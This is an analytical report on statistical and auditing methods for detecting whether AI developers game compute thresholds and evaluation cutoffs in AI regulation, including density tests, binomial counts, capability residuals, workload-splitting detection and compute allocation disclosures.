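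This choice would not affect a test based on profit, such as the reported $100 billion one, because the additional revenue and costs cancel out. But profit depends on other judgements, such as how many years a developer expects its chips to last. If the developer spreads their cost over six years instead of four, it reports more profit in the early years.

Annualising also magnifies changes in the timing of sales. Companies often calculate annualised revenue by multiplying one month's revenue by 12, so a company with $4.75 billion of revenue in September reports $57 billion. If it brings forward $250 million of October's sales, the annualised figure rises to $60 billion. A contract based on a full year's audited revenue would be much less sensitive to that shift.

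There is no public evidence that OpenAI used the higher figure to reach a contract milestone. It had an obvious commercial reason to prefer that figure, which was more comparable with Anthropic's and made OpenAI look larger.

### Evidence when there is only one event

A one-off milestone gives only one date, too little for a bunching estimate, and a premature declaration looks the same as fast progress. Pooling contracts hardly helps, because Amazon's redacted event, Tesla's robot milestone and OpenAI's AGI clause measure different things. The counterfactual is also different. It is the date on which the company would have reached or declared the milestone if no money had depended on it.

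Answering that question requires records, which might include forecasts from before the contract, drafts of the declaration, and messages about what the declaration would be worth. The developer's statements to other people are also useful. If it told an investor that its model could do most human work but told a regulator that the same model could barely help with research, it would need to explain at least one of those statements.

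Contract partners can often get such records more easily than regulators or the public. They can negotiate the right to audit the other side's accounts or logs, and if they sue, a court can order the other side to hand over documents. They also have a strong financial reason to look. J&J's former counterparties, for example, spent years in court pursuing a claim to more than $1 billion.

These safeguards work only while the parties' interests conflict. If a developer and its investor would both benefit from announcing a breakthrough, neither has much reason to question it, and people who buy shares because of the announcement have no right to audit the test. The parties can also settle a disagreement by changing the contract, as Microsoft and OpenAI did, and then nobody rules on whether the developer reached the milestone.

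Courts may also be too slow. The Auris judgment came almost seven years after the sale. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models expire in 2032, so a dispute over AGI that began in 2026 and took as long would have outlasted them.

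## Testing for a jump in the distribution when there are few models

A compute threshold applies to every developer, so an investigator can at least count the models on either side of it, which isn't possible with a one-off contract milestone. The bunching estimator measures the size of a pile-up, while a density test checks only whether the distribution of the running variable (here, training compute) jumps at the threshold, without trying to infer costs or elasticities. Economists routinely use density tests on samples of a thousand or more. Few models now exist near the compute thresholds, and estimates of their training compute are poor, so a density test would probably miss even widespread avoidance.

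### The standard density test

*Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design* (McCrary, 2007) proposed the test for studies that compare people just above and just below a cutoff. Those comparisons are fair only if people can't choose which side they are on. McCrary imagines a doctor who plans to give a heart drug to the patients in waiting room A and a placebo to those in room B. If some patients learn of the plan, they will crowd into room A, and the doctor can detect this by counting the patients in each room.

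For training compute, let x be the base-10 logarithm of a model's total, so that California's threshold is at x = 26. The test then has five steps:

1. Sort the models into narrow bins of width b, with a bin edge exactly at the threshold so that no bin mixes the two sides. The height of each bin is its count divided by n·b, where n is the total number of models.
2. On each side separately, fit a straight line to the bin heights within a distance h of the threshold. This distance is called the bandwidth. Bins close to the threshold get the most weight, and the weight falls steadily to zero at distance h.
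3. Extend each line to the threshold and read off its height there. Call the heights f₋ (from below) and f₊ (from above).
4. Take the log difference, θ = ln f₊ − ln f₋. It is zero if there is no jump and negative if models are more common just below the threshold.
5. Divide θ by its standard error:

SE = √[ (1/(n·h)) × (24/5) × (1/f₊ + 1/f₋) ]

If there is no jump, the result falls outside the range −1.96 to 1.96 in about 5% of samples.

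Using the test, McCrary found no significant jump at the winning threshold in elections to the US House of Representatives from 1900 to 1990, where nobody could easily arrange a narrow win. He did find strong evidence of a jump in House members' votes on bills, where party leaders can count supporters and trade favours beforehand.

The test assumes that the models are independent draws from a distribution that would be smooth at the threshold without the law, and that manipulation runs in one direction. Suppose teachers mark down some pupils who just passed an exam, so that they get into summer school, and mark up an equal number who just failed, so that they avoid it. The two groups cancel out and the test finds nothing. *Manipulation-Robust Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Ishihara and Sawada, 2020) states the condition formally, requiring that people who manipulate precisely do not move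 cases to both sides of the cutoff or take them from both sides. Most AI developers would rather be below a compute threshold, but one that wanted to advertise a run above 10^26 might push a slightly smaller run over it and help fill the gap above the threshold.

A more likely problem is that developers might leave a margin below the threshold because they can't predict their final totals exactly. If several aimed for 8.5 × 10^25, for example, the pile-up would end well below 10^26, and the distribution might not jump at the threshold.

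The standard error shows how many models the test needs. If the distribution is fairly level within the bandwidth, n·h·f₋ is roughly the number of models within distance h below the threshold, and n·h·f₊ the number above. Calling these m₋ and m₊,

SE ≈ √[ 4.8 × (1/m₋ + 1/m₊) ]

Suppose there are 32 models just below the threshold and eight just above. Then θ is ln(8/32), or −1.39, and its standard error is 0.87. Dividing θ by its standard error gives −1.6, so a fourfold difference among 40 models is not statistically significant. With five models on each side, the standard error would be about 1.4, and only a fifteenfold jump would be significant. Even that overstates what the test can do, because the standard error formula relies on a large-sample approximation. The smallest samples in McCrary's simulations had 1,000 observations. The test worked well there, with false alarms in roughly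 4% to 7% of samples.

Choosing a bin width is also difficult with few models. McCrary suggests starting with a width of 2σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of x, and finds that the exact width hardly matters if the bandwidth is more than about ten bins wide. With 40 models, each bin would be almost a third of a standard deviation wide, so a bandwidth of ten bins would cover more than three standard deviations, or most of the data. Narrower bins would reduce that span, but most of them would be empty.

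### A test without bins

Cattaneo, Jansson and Ma (2018), in *Manipulation testing based on density discontinuity*, avoid bins by working with the cumulative distribution F(x), the share of models with a total at or below x. Where models are common, F rises steeply, so its slope at any point is the density there. On each side of the threshold T, the test chooses the values of β₀, β₁ and β₂ that minimise

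Σ [ F(xᵢ) − β₀ − β₁(xᵢ − T) − β₂(xᵢ − T)² ]² × K((xᵢ − T)/h)

where the sum runs over the models on that side and K gives more weight to those near the threshold. The slope β₁ is the estimated density. The test statistic is

z = (f₊ − f₋) / SE(f₊ − f₋)

and the investigator compares it with the normal distribution, as before. The method also allows curves of higher order, and its software can choose the bandwidth automatically.

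A restricted version of the test lets the two curves differ only in their slope at the threshold. With the quadratic above, this cuts the number of coefficients from six to four and gives the test more power, provided the restriction is true. Bunching could easily make the restriction false, because a pile-up that builds towards the threshold changes how fast the density is rising there as well as its height.

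The test by Cattaneo and colleagues doesn't use bins, but it still assumes a random sample from a large population, with enough cases near the threshold on each side. In small samples the fitted curves can be far from the true density, and the software sometimes returns a negative estimate, even though a density can't be negative.

### When the test finds no jump

A test with little data will rarely be significant, whether or not anyone manipulated the running variable. Fitzgerald (2024), in *Manipulation Tests in Regression Discontinuity Design*, argues that researchers routinely treat an insignificant result as proof that nobody did. Because they want to show that there was no manipulation, this practice even rewards them for throwing data away. In AI, it would reward secrecy, because the fewer totals developers publish, the less likely a test is to find a jump.

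The remedy is an equivalence test, which puts the burden of proof on the person who says that there is no meaningful jump. The investigator first decides on the largest ratio of the two heights, ε, that would be too small to matter. There is good evidence of no meaningful jump only if the whole interval

θ ± 1.645 × SE

lies between −ln ε and ln ε. The multiplier of 1.645 gives a 5% risk of wrongly declaring the distribution smooth.

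Fitzgerald applied this to 45 data sets from 36 political science publications, with ε = 1.5, a generous tolerance that allows for a jump of up to 50% upwards or 33% downwards. In 44% of cases the data could not rule out a larger jump, although the median sample had 1,450 observations. Bringing that share below 5% would require treating a 4.5-fold difference as negligible.

The test would do far worse with AI models. With ε = 1.5, the standard error has to be below 0.25 even if the estimated jump is zero. By the approximate formula, that takes at least 158 models within the bandwidth on each side of the threshold. With 14 on each side, an estimated jump of zero could rule out only jumps of fourfold or more.

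### How many models are near the thresholds

There appears to be no published bunching estimate or density test for AI training compute. The best public source for a rough look is Epoch AI's list of models at or above 10^25 FLOP, which ends in mid-2025.

| Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Models on the list |
|---|---|
| 10^25 to under 2 × 10^25 | 9 |
| 2 × 10^25 to under 5 × 10^25 | 10 |
| 5 × 10^25 to under 10^26 | 4 |
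| 10^26 to under 2 × 10^26 | 1 |
| 2 × 10^26 or more | 1 |
| No estimate | 8 |

The list can't support a test at 10^25 because Epoch compiled it by searching for models that seemed to be above that threshold. A density test would show an enormous jump created by the search itself. In describing the search, Epoch mentions a few models a little below 10^25, such as Llama-3 70B at 6.3 × 10^24, and the 22 models it could not rule out may include others. The number of models between half the threshold and the threshold could therefore be well below or well above nine.

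With so few models, a single judgement about one model's compute matters. Inflection AI said that training Inflection-2.5 used 40% as much compute as GPT-4, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP based on Epoch's figure for GPT-4. Epoch instead recorded 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, assuming that the model used at least as much compute as its weaker predecessor. This assumption was reasonable, but it moved the model across the EU threshold.

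At 10^26, the list does include models on both sides. Between half and double the threshold, four models are below and one is above. If each model were equally likely to fall on either side, at least four of the five would be below 19% of the time. Most of these models preceded the laws now in force, although the revoked US executive order had used the same threshold. The model above is Claude Opus 4, with a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10^26. Nesov's revised guess for Anthropic's Opus 4 series, about 7 × 10^25, would put it below. All five would then be below, which would happen by chance only 3% of the time, so one analyst's revised guess would be enough to make the result statistically significant at the 5% level.

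### The power of a simple count

With so few models, an exact binomial test is a better choice than either density test. It counts the models in a narrow band around the threshold and asks how often a fair coin would put at least that many on the lower side. If there are n models, the chance of k or more below is

P = Σ C(n, i) / 2^n, for i from k to n

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i models from n. The formula needs no approximation, however small n is.

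With ten models, eight or more would fall below by chance 5.5% of the time, just too often for a test at the 5% level. Nine or more would do so 1.1% of the time, so nine must lie below. Now suppose developers really are avoiding the threshold, and each model has an 80% chance of lying below. Nine or ten will do so in

10 × 0.8^9 × 0.2 + 0.8^10 ≈ 0.38

or 38% of cases. The test would miss the avoidance more often than it found it, although models were four times as likely to be below the threshold as above.

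| Models in the band | Number that must lie below | Detection if the true chance is 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 5% | 15% | 38% | 74% |
| 20 | 15 | 13% | 42% | 80% | 99% |
| 40 | 26 | 32% | 81% | 99% | nearly 100% |

A test with forty models could detect strong avoidance but would usually miss it if each model had only a 60% chance of lying below the threshold. An insignificant result from ten models provides very little information. If six of the ten lie below the threshold, the 95% confidence interval for the true chance runs from 26% to 88%, which includes both no avoidance and heavy avoidance.

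This test is more powerful than McCrary's density test because it assumes that the two sides should hold equal numbers, whereas McCrary's allows for a slope. That assumption should worry an investigator. A split of 32 to eight was not significant in the density test, but if each side were equally likely, a split at least that lopsided in favour of the lower side would occur only about once in 11,000 tries.

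Very large models are usually scarcer than merely large ones, so the density of models probably falls as compute rises. If it halves with each doubling of compute, a band from half to double the threshold should have two thirds of its models below the threshold even without a law. With ten models, all ten would have to lie below for a significant result. If each model had an 80% chance of lying below, the test would detect this 11% of the time, compared with 38% if the density were flat. A narrower band reduces this problem, because within 10% of the threshold the expected share below is only 55%. But that band would hold only about seven models by the end of 2028, if models are as dense around 10^26 as the forecast discussed earlier implies for the range just below it. All seven would have to lie below for a significant result, and with the same 80% chance for each model, this would happen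 21% of the time.

### Errors in the totals

So far the calculations have treated every total as exact. Suppose instead that every developer near the EU threshold stops at 10^24.975 operations, which is 9.4 × 10^24 or about 6% below the line. Outsiders estimate the totals with a typical error (standard deviation) of 0.2 in log10, a factor of about 1.6 in either direction. The share of models that appear to be below the threshold is then

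Φ(0.025 / 0.2) ≈ 0.55

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. All of them avoided the threshold, but the data would look almost like coin tosses. With ten models the binomial test would detect the avoidance 2% of the time, and with 40 models 13% of the time.

An error of 0.2 is optimistic. Epoch AI labels records in its main database "confident" if they are accurate within a factor of three, "likely" within a factor of ten and "speculative" within a factor of 30. According to its *Changelog*, these ranges are 90% confidence intervals. If the errors are normally distributed on a base-10 logarithmic scale, the standard deviations are 0.29, 0.61 and 0.90.

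The EU's 30% margin for developers' own estimates is much tighter. Treated as another 90% interval, it implies a standard deviation of about 0.07.

| Quality of the totals | Standard deviation in log10 | Share that appear below | Models needed for an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical error of 7% | 0.03 | 80% | about 18 |
| EU margin of 30% | 0.07 | 64% | about 80 |
| Example above | 0.20 | 55% | about 620 |
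| Epoch, "confident" | 0.29 | 53% | about 1,300 |
| Epoch, "likely" | 0.61 | 52% | about 5,700 |
| Epoch, "speculative" | 0.90 | 51% | about 12,500 |

The last column assumes the most extreme response possible, in which every developer in the band stops just short of the threshold. It also leaves out models outside the band that estimation errors would place inside it, which would dilute the pattern further. No realistic number of models would therefore be enough to detect a jump using outside estimates.

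Developers' own totals would have smaller errors. They are also the numbers that a dishonest developer would falsify.

### Models are not independent draws

Density tests and the binomial test treat each model as a separate piece of evidence. Of the 33 models on Epoch's list, 19 come from three companies: eight from OpenAI, six from Google and five from Anthropic. A company may set the size of several models in one decision, or build a new model on an old one. Epoch thinks OpenAI's o1 and o3 probably started from a model at least as capable as GPT-4o, in which case they share much of the same training compute.

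In the worst case, ten models near the threshold come from two developers, each of which made a single choice that put all five of its models on the same side. Even if neither developer cares about the law, there is a 25% chance that all ten models fall below the threshold. The binomial test treats the models as independent, which would put the chance of nine or more falling below at only 1.1%, so it would raise far too many false alarms. Counting each developer once would solve this but make the sample even smaller.

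Rapid growth in training compute also makes a jump harder to detect. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval from fourfold to sixfold. At that pace, the frontier moves from 10% below a threshold to 10% above it in about six weeks. A developer that trains one leading model a year might go from 4 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 operations without training a model near the threshold. To collect 40 models, an investigator would probably have to combine several years in which chips, prices and training methods all changed.

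Those changes can reduce the number of models above a threshold even if the law has no effect. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes reports that companies were getting too little benefit from ever larger pretraining runs, and says that many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing. If developers decided around 10^26 operations that more pretraining was a poor investment, the shortage of larger models would look much like avoidance. A gradual decline should not produce a sharp jump at the threshold, but an analyst with only a few dozen imprecise totals could not tell a decline from a jump.

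Round numbers produce sharp features in the distribution even without manipulation. Inflection AI reported a total of about 10^25 FLOP for Inflection-2 in 2023, before the EU had adopted its law, and a team might choose 10^26 as a target because it is round. The investigator can look for similar pile-ups at 10^24 or 5 × 10^25, which have little or no legal importance, as Kleven and Waseem did with round incomes. McCrary's basic formula puts a value exactly at the cutoff in the bin above it, but California regulates only models above 10^26, so an exact 10^26 belongs in the bin below.

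Unpublished training compute totals may be the hardest problem. Epoch AI has a compute figure for 1,429 of the 3,731 models in its database, or 38%. On its list of the largest models, all eight without an estimate come from OpenAI or Google. Suppose 20 models lie near the threshold, ten on each side, and no developer has altered its plans. If developers disclose nine of the ten totals below the threshold but only two of the ten above it, outsiders will see a split of nine to two, which chance alone would produce about 3% of the time. Selective disclosure can also hide a real cluster of models just below the threshold, if developers that stopped short of it prefer not to reveal that they did.

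Partial disclosures are hard to use. Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26 operations shows that those models are below the threshold, but not how far below. Many of the models used considerably less, so they may fall outside any narrow band around the threshold, and an investigator who counted all of them as "just below" would report a cluster that doesn't exist.

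### What a regulator would need

A regulator could overcome several of these obstacles by collecting the right data:

- The total for every run in a wide band on both sides of the threshold, from about a third of it to three times as much. Cancelled and unreleased runs should be included, so that developers can't choose which ones to show.
- Unrounded totals, all calculated in the same way, with fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and synthetic data listed separately. A typical error of 7% or less would keep most models on the correct side in the example above.
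- The date and planned size of each run, recorded before it began.
- The developer, any earlier model on which the new one was built, and whether the developer had already crossed the threshold.
- Several years of comparable totals from before the rule, or from places where it does not apply.

Before looking at the totals, the regulator should also set the band, the test and the smallest jump that would matter. Otherwise, it could try several bands and report the most striking result.

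The EU is closer to having such data for California's threshold than for its own. Providers must notify the Commission of models above 10^25, and those models will fall on both sides of 10^26. The Commission must also ensure that a list of models with systemic risk is published. But a test at the EU's own threshold would also need data on models just below it, such as one at 9.5 × 10^24, and neither the notices nor the list would normally cover those.

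The Commission can ask providers for more information. Its AI Office, which supervises these models, sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Such requests help only with training runs that the regulator knows about. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a report published by the EU's Joint Research Centre, discusses how hard it is to verify both declared and undeclared training runs.

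Even with complete and accurate records, there would be few models to test. On the same rough forecast, about 50 models would lie between half and double the 10^26 threshold by the end of 2028. If two thirds of them would have been below the threshold without any avoidance, a significant result would require at least 40 of the 50 to be below it. If avoidance raised each model's chance of being below the threshold to 80%, a regulator with perfect data would detect it 58% of the time, and less often if several of the models came from the same developer.

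## Evidence of gaming beyond the pile-up

Counting the models on either side of a threshold uses only one fact about each model. Investigators can run more tests if they also know when a developer planned a training run, how capable the finished model is and what other computing the developer did alongside the run, but each test will cast suspicion on some honest developers.

### Before and after a threshold

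If a law causes a cluster, the cluster should appear only after lawmakers announce the threshold, and only at that value. To check this, an investigator needs compute totals from before and after the announcement, and a comparison value at which no duty begins. At each value, the investigator divides the number of models just below by the number just above, then compares how the two ratios changed. Here is an invented example:

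| Value | Before (below / above) | After (below / above) | Change in ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP, regulated | 12 / 10 | 27 / 9 | 1.2 to 3.0 |
| 3 × 10^25 FLOP, no duty begins | 15 / 12 | 20 / 16 | 1.25 to 1.25 |

The ratio at the threshold rose 2.5-fold, while the ratio at the comparison value stayed the same. The natural logarithm of this change is 0.92, with a standard error of 0.77 (the square root of the sum of 1/n over all eight counts), so it is only 1.2 standard errors from zero. Using a comparison value guards against bias but adds random error, and 121 models are still too few to distinguish the change from chance.

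A run belongs to the period in which the developer fixed its size, even if it finished much later, so the investigator also needs dated plans. Too few models had passed 10^26 by 2025 to apply this test to that threshold, although its legal history suits the test well. A US executive order attached a reporting duty to the threshold in 2023, a new administration revoked the order in January 2025, and California's law took effect a year later. A cluster that faded in 2025 and returned in 2026 would be hard to explain without these legal changes.

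The main innocent explanation is that something else changed at the same time. For example, Anthropic attributed the modest compute totals of its 2026 models to better algorithms. The comparison value helps test this explanation, because better algorithms should shrink runs of every size.

Developers that sell only in China are a poor additional control group. Although neither California's law nor the EU's would cover them, American export controls limit the chips they can buy, and those rules have changed several times since 2022.

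### Models too capable for their reported compute

Just as French firms that under-declared their staff seemed to invest heavily in each worker, a model whose developer understates its compute should seem unusually capable for the amount reported. An investigator can measure this with

residual = score − (a + b·log₁₀C + c·t)

where C is the reported compute, t is the release date, and a, b and c come from a line fitted to models far from any threshold. The date term allows for the general improvement in algorithms. If models reported just below the threshold have clearly positive residuals on average, some of the work behind them may be missing from their totals.

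If ten times as much compute adds 15 points to a capability index, and scores typically fall 5 points above or below the fitted line, then the typical error is equivalent to a factor of about 2.2 in compute. That was Epoch AI's average error when it inferred compute from benchmark scores.

| True compute, relative to the reported total | Extra points | Models needed for an 80% chance of detection |
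|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 1.2 | about 110 |
| 2 times | 4.5 | 8 |
| 10 times | 15 | 1 |

The last column assumes that every model in the group has the same shortfall. A developer that hid 5% of its compute to get under the threshold would gain only 0.3 points, which is too small to detect in any realistic sample. The test is better suited to large omissions, such as leaving out the compute used to train a teacher model far above the threshold when its student needed little training of its own.

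Efficient developers will fail this test for legitimate reasons. Better data, better algorithms and training on questions that resemble the benchmark's all raise the score without adding to compute. An investigator can partly correct for this by comparing a developer's models with each other, because the developer's methods should help all of its models. If only those between 9 × 10^25 and 10^26 do unusually well, efficiency is a weak explanation.

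A positive residual also can't show that the law required the developer to count the missing work. California's definition doesn't mention distillation, so a student model could score 15 points above the line even if its developer reported the total correctly.

### Growth in what the rules leave out

When Chinese companies relabelled costs as research, their other expenses fell. If a developer relabels work to stay below a compute threshold, there should instead be a rise in the compute reported under categories that don't count toward the threshold, such as failed runs, small experiments and text generation.

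Suppose developers normally use half as much uncounted compute as counted compute. One of them reports 9.5 × 10^25 operations for a model and used another 7.6 × 10^25 on uncounted work, a ratio of 80%. If it moved x operations out of the count, the original ratio was

(7.6 × 10^25 − x) / (9.5 × 10^25 + x) = 0.5

which gives x = 1.9 × 10^25. The developer would originally have counted 1.14 × 10^26 operations, which is above the line.

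That estimate depends entirely on the normal ratio of one half. A developer could have a ratio of 80% because it had many crashes or was experimenting to prepare for a larger model. The use of reinforcement learning and synthetic data has also grown throughout the industry, which should raise the ratio for models of all sizes. A rise confined to models just below the threshold would therefore be suspicious. If developers are gaming the threshold, the rise should also be larger in categories that California omits than in those the EU counts, such as synthetic data.

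*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes seven principles for counting that limit gaming without discouraging responsible risk management. These two aims can conflict over safety work. Counting it towards the threshold gives a developer near the line a reason to do less of it, while excluding it gives the developer a reason to label other work as "safety".

Outsiders can run the first two tests with published totals, even poor ones. For the third, they need a breakdown of how a developer used its chips, and developers have only begun to publish such breakdowns.

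### Scores just past a cutoff

There are more evaluation scores than compute totals because each model is run on many tests. Investigators can borrow two methods from research on academic journals, which prefer results that reach a conventional level of statistical significance.

The simpler method is the caliper test, in which an investigator counts the results on either side of the cutoff within a narrow band, the caliper. If 60 scores lie within two percentage points of their cutoffs and 41 of them are on the favoured side, chance would put 41 or more there only about 0.3% of the time. The investigator can combine scores from different tests in one count by measuring each score's distance from its own cutoff, but must first reverse the direction of tests on which developers want a low score. Otherwise the two kinds of gaming will cancel out.

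Coarse scores can mislead an investigator. On a test of 200 questions with a cutoff of 100 correct answers, a caliper of two percentage points includes four possible scores below the cutoff (96 to 99) and five at or above it (100 to 104). Even if every score were equally common, 56% of results would be at or above the cutoff.

A pile-up can also have more defensible explanations. A developer might keep adding safety training until its model passes, which is a real response to the rule and probably what the rule's writers wanted. It might also publish only the tests on which its models did well. The caliper test can't distinguish either of these from running a test repeatedly and reporting the results selectively.

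The other method uses p-values. A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme as the one observed, and researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. P-hacking means trying several analyses and reporting one with a p-value below 0.05. In *Detecting p-Hacking*, Elliott, Kudrin and Wüthrich (2022) derived the shapes that the distribution of p-values across many studies can take without p-hacking. All p-values are equally likely when there is no real effect, and small ones are more likely than large ones when there is. The distribution across studies combines these flat and falling curves, so under fairly general conditions it should also be flat or falling, and a hump just below 0.05 is evidence of p-hacking.

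They also derived tighter limits for common statistical tests. In a one-sided test with normally distributed errors, the height of the curve at p can never exceed

exp(z² / 2)

where z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p. At p = 0.05, z is 1.645 and the limit is 3.9 times the height of a flat curve. It follows that at most about 4.2% of p-values should fall between 0.04 and 0.05, whatever the real effects are. A hundred such values among 1,000 would be far too many, even if the curve never rose. If journals also reject insignificant results, however, these tests can't separate the journals' choices from the researchers'.

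For AI, the method fits studies that report a p-value, such as trials of whether a model helps novices with a dangerous task. A developer that wants to report no significant uplift would prefer a p-value just above 0.05, so gaming would show up as a curve that rises as it crosses 0.05. Seeing that clearly would take hundreds of trials. The theory doesn't extend to ordinary benchmark scores, because there is no reason to expect AI models' abilities to follow a falling curve.

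### Repeating the test

With access to the model, an independent evaluator can check a single score directly. Suppose a trigger is set at 50%. A developer reports 47% on 200 questions, and the evaluator gets 58% on 400 new questions of the same kind. The standard error of the gap is

√(0.47 × 0.53 / 200 + 0.58 × 0.42 / 400) ≈ 0.043

or 4.3 points. The gap of 11 points is 2.6 standard errors, and chance would produce one at least that large about 1% of the time.

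Using the developer's own questions makes the comparison more precise, because neither run can score higher by drawing easier questions. Suppose the model answered 30 questions correctly only in the evaluator's run and eight only in the developer's. The net difference is again 22 questions, or 11 points, but its standard error is √38 questions, or 3.1 points. A gap this large would now arise by chance less than once in a thousand tries. New questions are still useful because they can reveal whether a model has memorised the old ones.

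The size of the gap can also help the evaluator identify its cause. If the developer had run the test five times with new questions and reported the lowest score, that score would be about 4 points too low on average. Picking the lowest of five runs would therefore be unlikely to explain the whole 11-point gap, so the evaluator would look for a difference in tools, prompts, grading or model version.

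Any of those differences could be innocent, so the evaluator should run the test twice. The first run copies the developer's set-up exactly. If the score doesn't match, either the model is a different version or the report is wrong. The second run uses the best elicitation the evaluator can manage. If the first score matches but the second is higher, the developer reported its result accurately but tested the model weakly. LMArena ran a rough version of the first check when it added the released Llama 4 Maverick, which ranked far below the version Meta had submitted earlier.

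Few evaluators can do this for dangerous abilities, because it requires a version of the model without its safeguards. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessments rely on public information and products. They want auditors to choose their own measures and criteria rather than only confirm the ones a company selected.

### Workloads divided to stay below a limit

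A developer might also divide one large training job into parts, each too small for a cloud provider to report. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, compare this with splitting a bank deposit to avoid a reporting requirement. They propose that cloud providers look for such splitting using records the providers mostly keep already, without reading customers' code or data.

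The first step is to classify each workload by three signals:

- the total number of operations
- the number of operations per second
- the speed at which its machines exchange data

A workload counts as training if it exceeds all three limits or if the customer declares it to be training. If it exceeds only some of the limits, it is "potentially training". The limit on total operations has to be far below the legal threshold because the aim is to find parts of a larger job. For a threshold of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10^24.

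In the second step, the provider, which must have checked each customer's identity, adds up the customer's jobs that ran one after another and those that ran side by side while exchanging large amounts of data. If the combined total or speed exceeds a limit, the provider marks the customer "to-be-inspected". A customer with eight flagged jobs of 1.5 × 10^25 operations each would reach 1.2 × 10^26 and be inspected.

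Seferis and Fist ran no experiment, so the method has no measured accuracy or false-alarm rate. They argue that it should work because disguising a job can add activity but can't remove the computing that training needs. They accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer real cases, and expect the false alarms to be little burden because few companies can afford to train the largest models.

That expectation looks optimistic. They would set the speed limit so low that a frontier training run kept under it would take three or four years. Doing 10^26 operations in three years requires about 10^18 operations per second, which roughly 1,100 H100 chips can reach at full speed. Plenty of companies use that many chips just to run a chatbot, and the method would flag them on speed alone. Honest customers also divide their work, for instance when a run crashes or another provider is cheaper.

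The method could miss a job whose parts train almost independently and exchange hardly any data, because the provider could not connect them. Researchers have trained models this way, but the examples that Seferis and Fist discuss had at most about a billion parameters. The method also requires providers to share reports with each other or a central body, which they do only partially so far. It would be weakest for a developer that owns its data centres, because the company under suspicion would also keep the records.

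### Compute disclosures

A more ambitious proposal is for developers to account for all their computing. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) recommends that companies regularly report how they use their chips and that an outside auditor check the reports. Lifland wants the reports mainly as a basis for slowing down AI development, but they would also show whether uncounted computing grows near a threshold.

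*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how this could work. The company would log every workload in GPU-hours (the number of chips multiplied by the hours they run), along with the type of chip, the time and the user. For each research job, the log would also include the code and data, any other jobs it started and any AI agent that launched it. For each job that runs a finished model, the log would include which model it was, how much text it processed and whether the output went into training, which would help a regulator find synthetic data.

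The company would then convert different chips to a common unit and separate research that makes models more capable from everything else. Work that improves both capability and safety would count as capability research. In Dean and Larsen's illustrative report, 66% of compute goes to improving capabilities, 19% to serving customers and 4% to other research, with the rest idle or running safeguards.

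Each report would describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the company had classed as not improving capabilities. Each project's chance of selection would be proportional to its compute, so a large mislabelled project would be more likely to appear than a small one. If 10% of the compute in that category were mislabelled, a sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including at least one mislabelled project. The chance would be 79% if 5% were mislabelled, and 45% if 2% were. The auditor would still have to recognise the mislabelled project from its description, or from the code and data behind it.

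Sampling a log can't find work that was never recorded in it. As Lifland points out, an auditor has to check both that the visible compute follows the claimed allocation and that no other compute exists. The second check needs evidence from outside the log, such as chip deliveries and electricity bills.

Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown if a company is determined to cheat. They argue that additional auditing could limit the error to about 6% even in that case, but no company has yet built the system, so the error rate has not been measured. When they announced the proposal, they said they were "not very confident in any given detail".

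An error of 6% might be acceptable for monitoring a whole company but not for enforcing a compute threshold. A company that runs 500,000 H100s for a year at 40% of their peak speed performs about 6 × 10^27 operations. Six percent of that is almost 4 × 10^26, enough to hide a training run nearly four times the size of California's threshold. An auditor checking one model's total would have to trace that model's jobs through the log.

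#### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic published its own compute allocation in September 2026, two months before Dean and Larsen's proposal. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers this allocation, along with how much AI research Claude does and how well people oversee the company's agents. Anthropic called compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported the figures in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

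| | Dean and Larsen's proposal | Anthropic's disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Period | For example, every two weeks | 13 to 20 July 2026 |
| Safety's share of research compute | About 6% in the illustrative report | About 6% |
| Work that helps both safety and capability | Counts as capability research | Left out of the safety share |
| Outside check | Auditor verifies each report | Planned |

When Anthropic counted only the research that AI carries out, safety's share was about 12%. The company called its estimates conservative, partly because they leave out the computing for safety classifiers, which screen for misuse. It also described the measures as prototypes and said comparing laboratories would require common methods and independent verification.

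A company can easily choose a favourable week to report, and unusual work can distort a single week's figures even if it doesn't. There is no sign that Anthropic picked its week for the result. The disclosure also gives percentages without the total for any one model, so it can't show which Claude models were below 10^26. Repeating the disclosure would make it useful for detecting gaming, because it would show any sudden move of compute between categories just as a law took effect.

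Even a full audit would have limits. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. The first is the best of current practice, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth. They consider the third and fourth not yet feasible. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, similarly concludes that the technical tools for checking workloads aren't ready for use. For now, audits are more likely to catch careless relabelling than well-organised deception.

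### How often a flag is right

Suppose that developers gamed 5% of cases, that a test flags 80% of those, and that it also flags 10% of honest cases. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a flagged case is a gamed one:

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.04 / 0.135 ≈ 0.30

Out of 1,000 cases, the test would correctly flag 40 and wrongly flag 95. About 70% of flags would therefore be wrong, even though the test is much better than most of those available for AI. For 90% of flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.5%.

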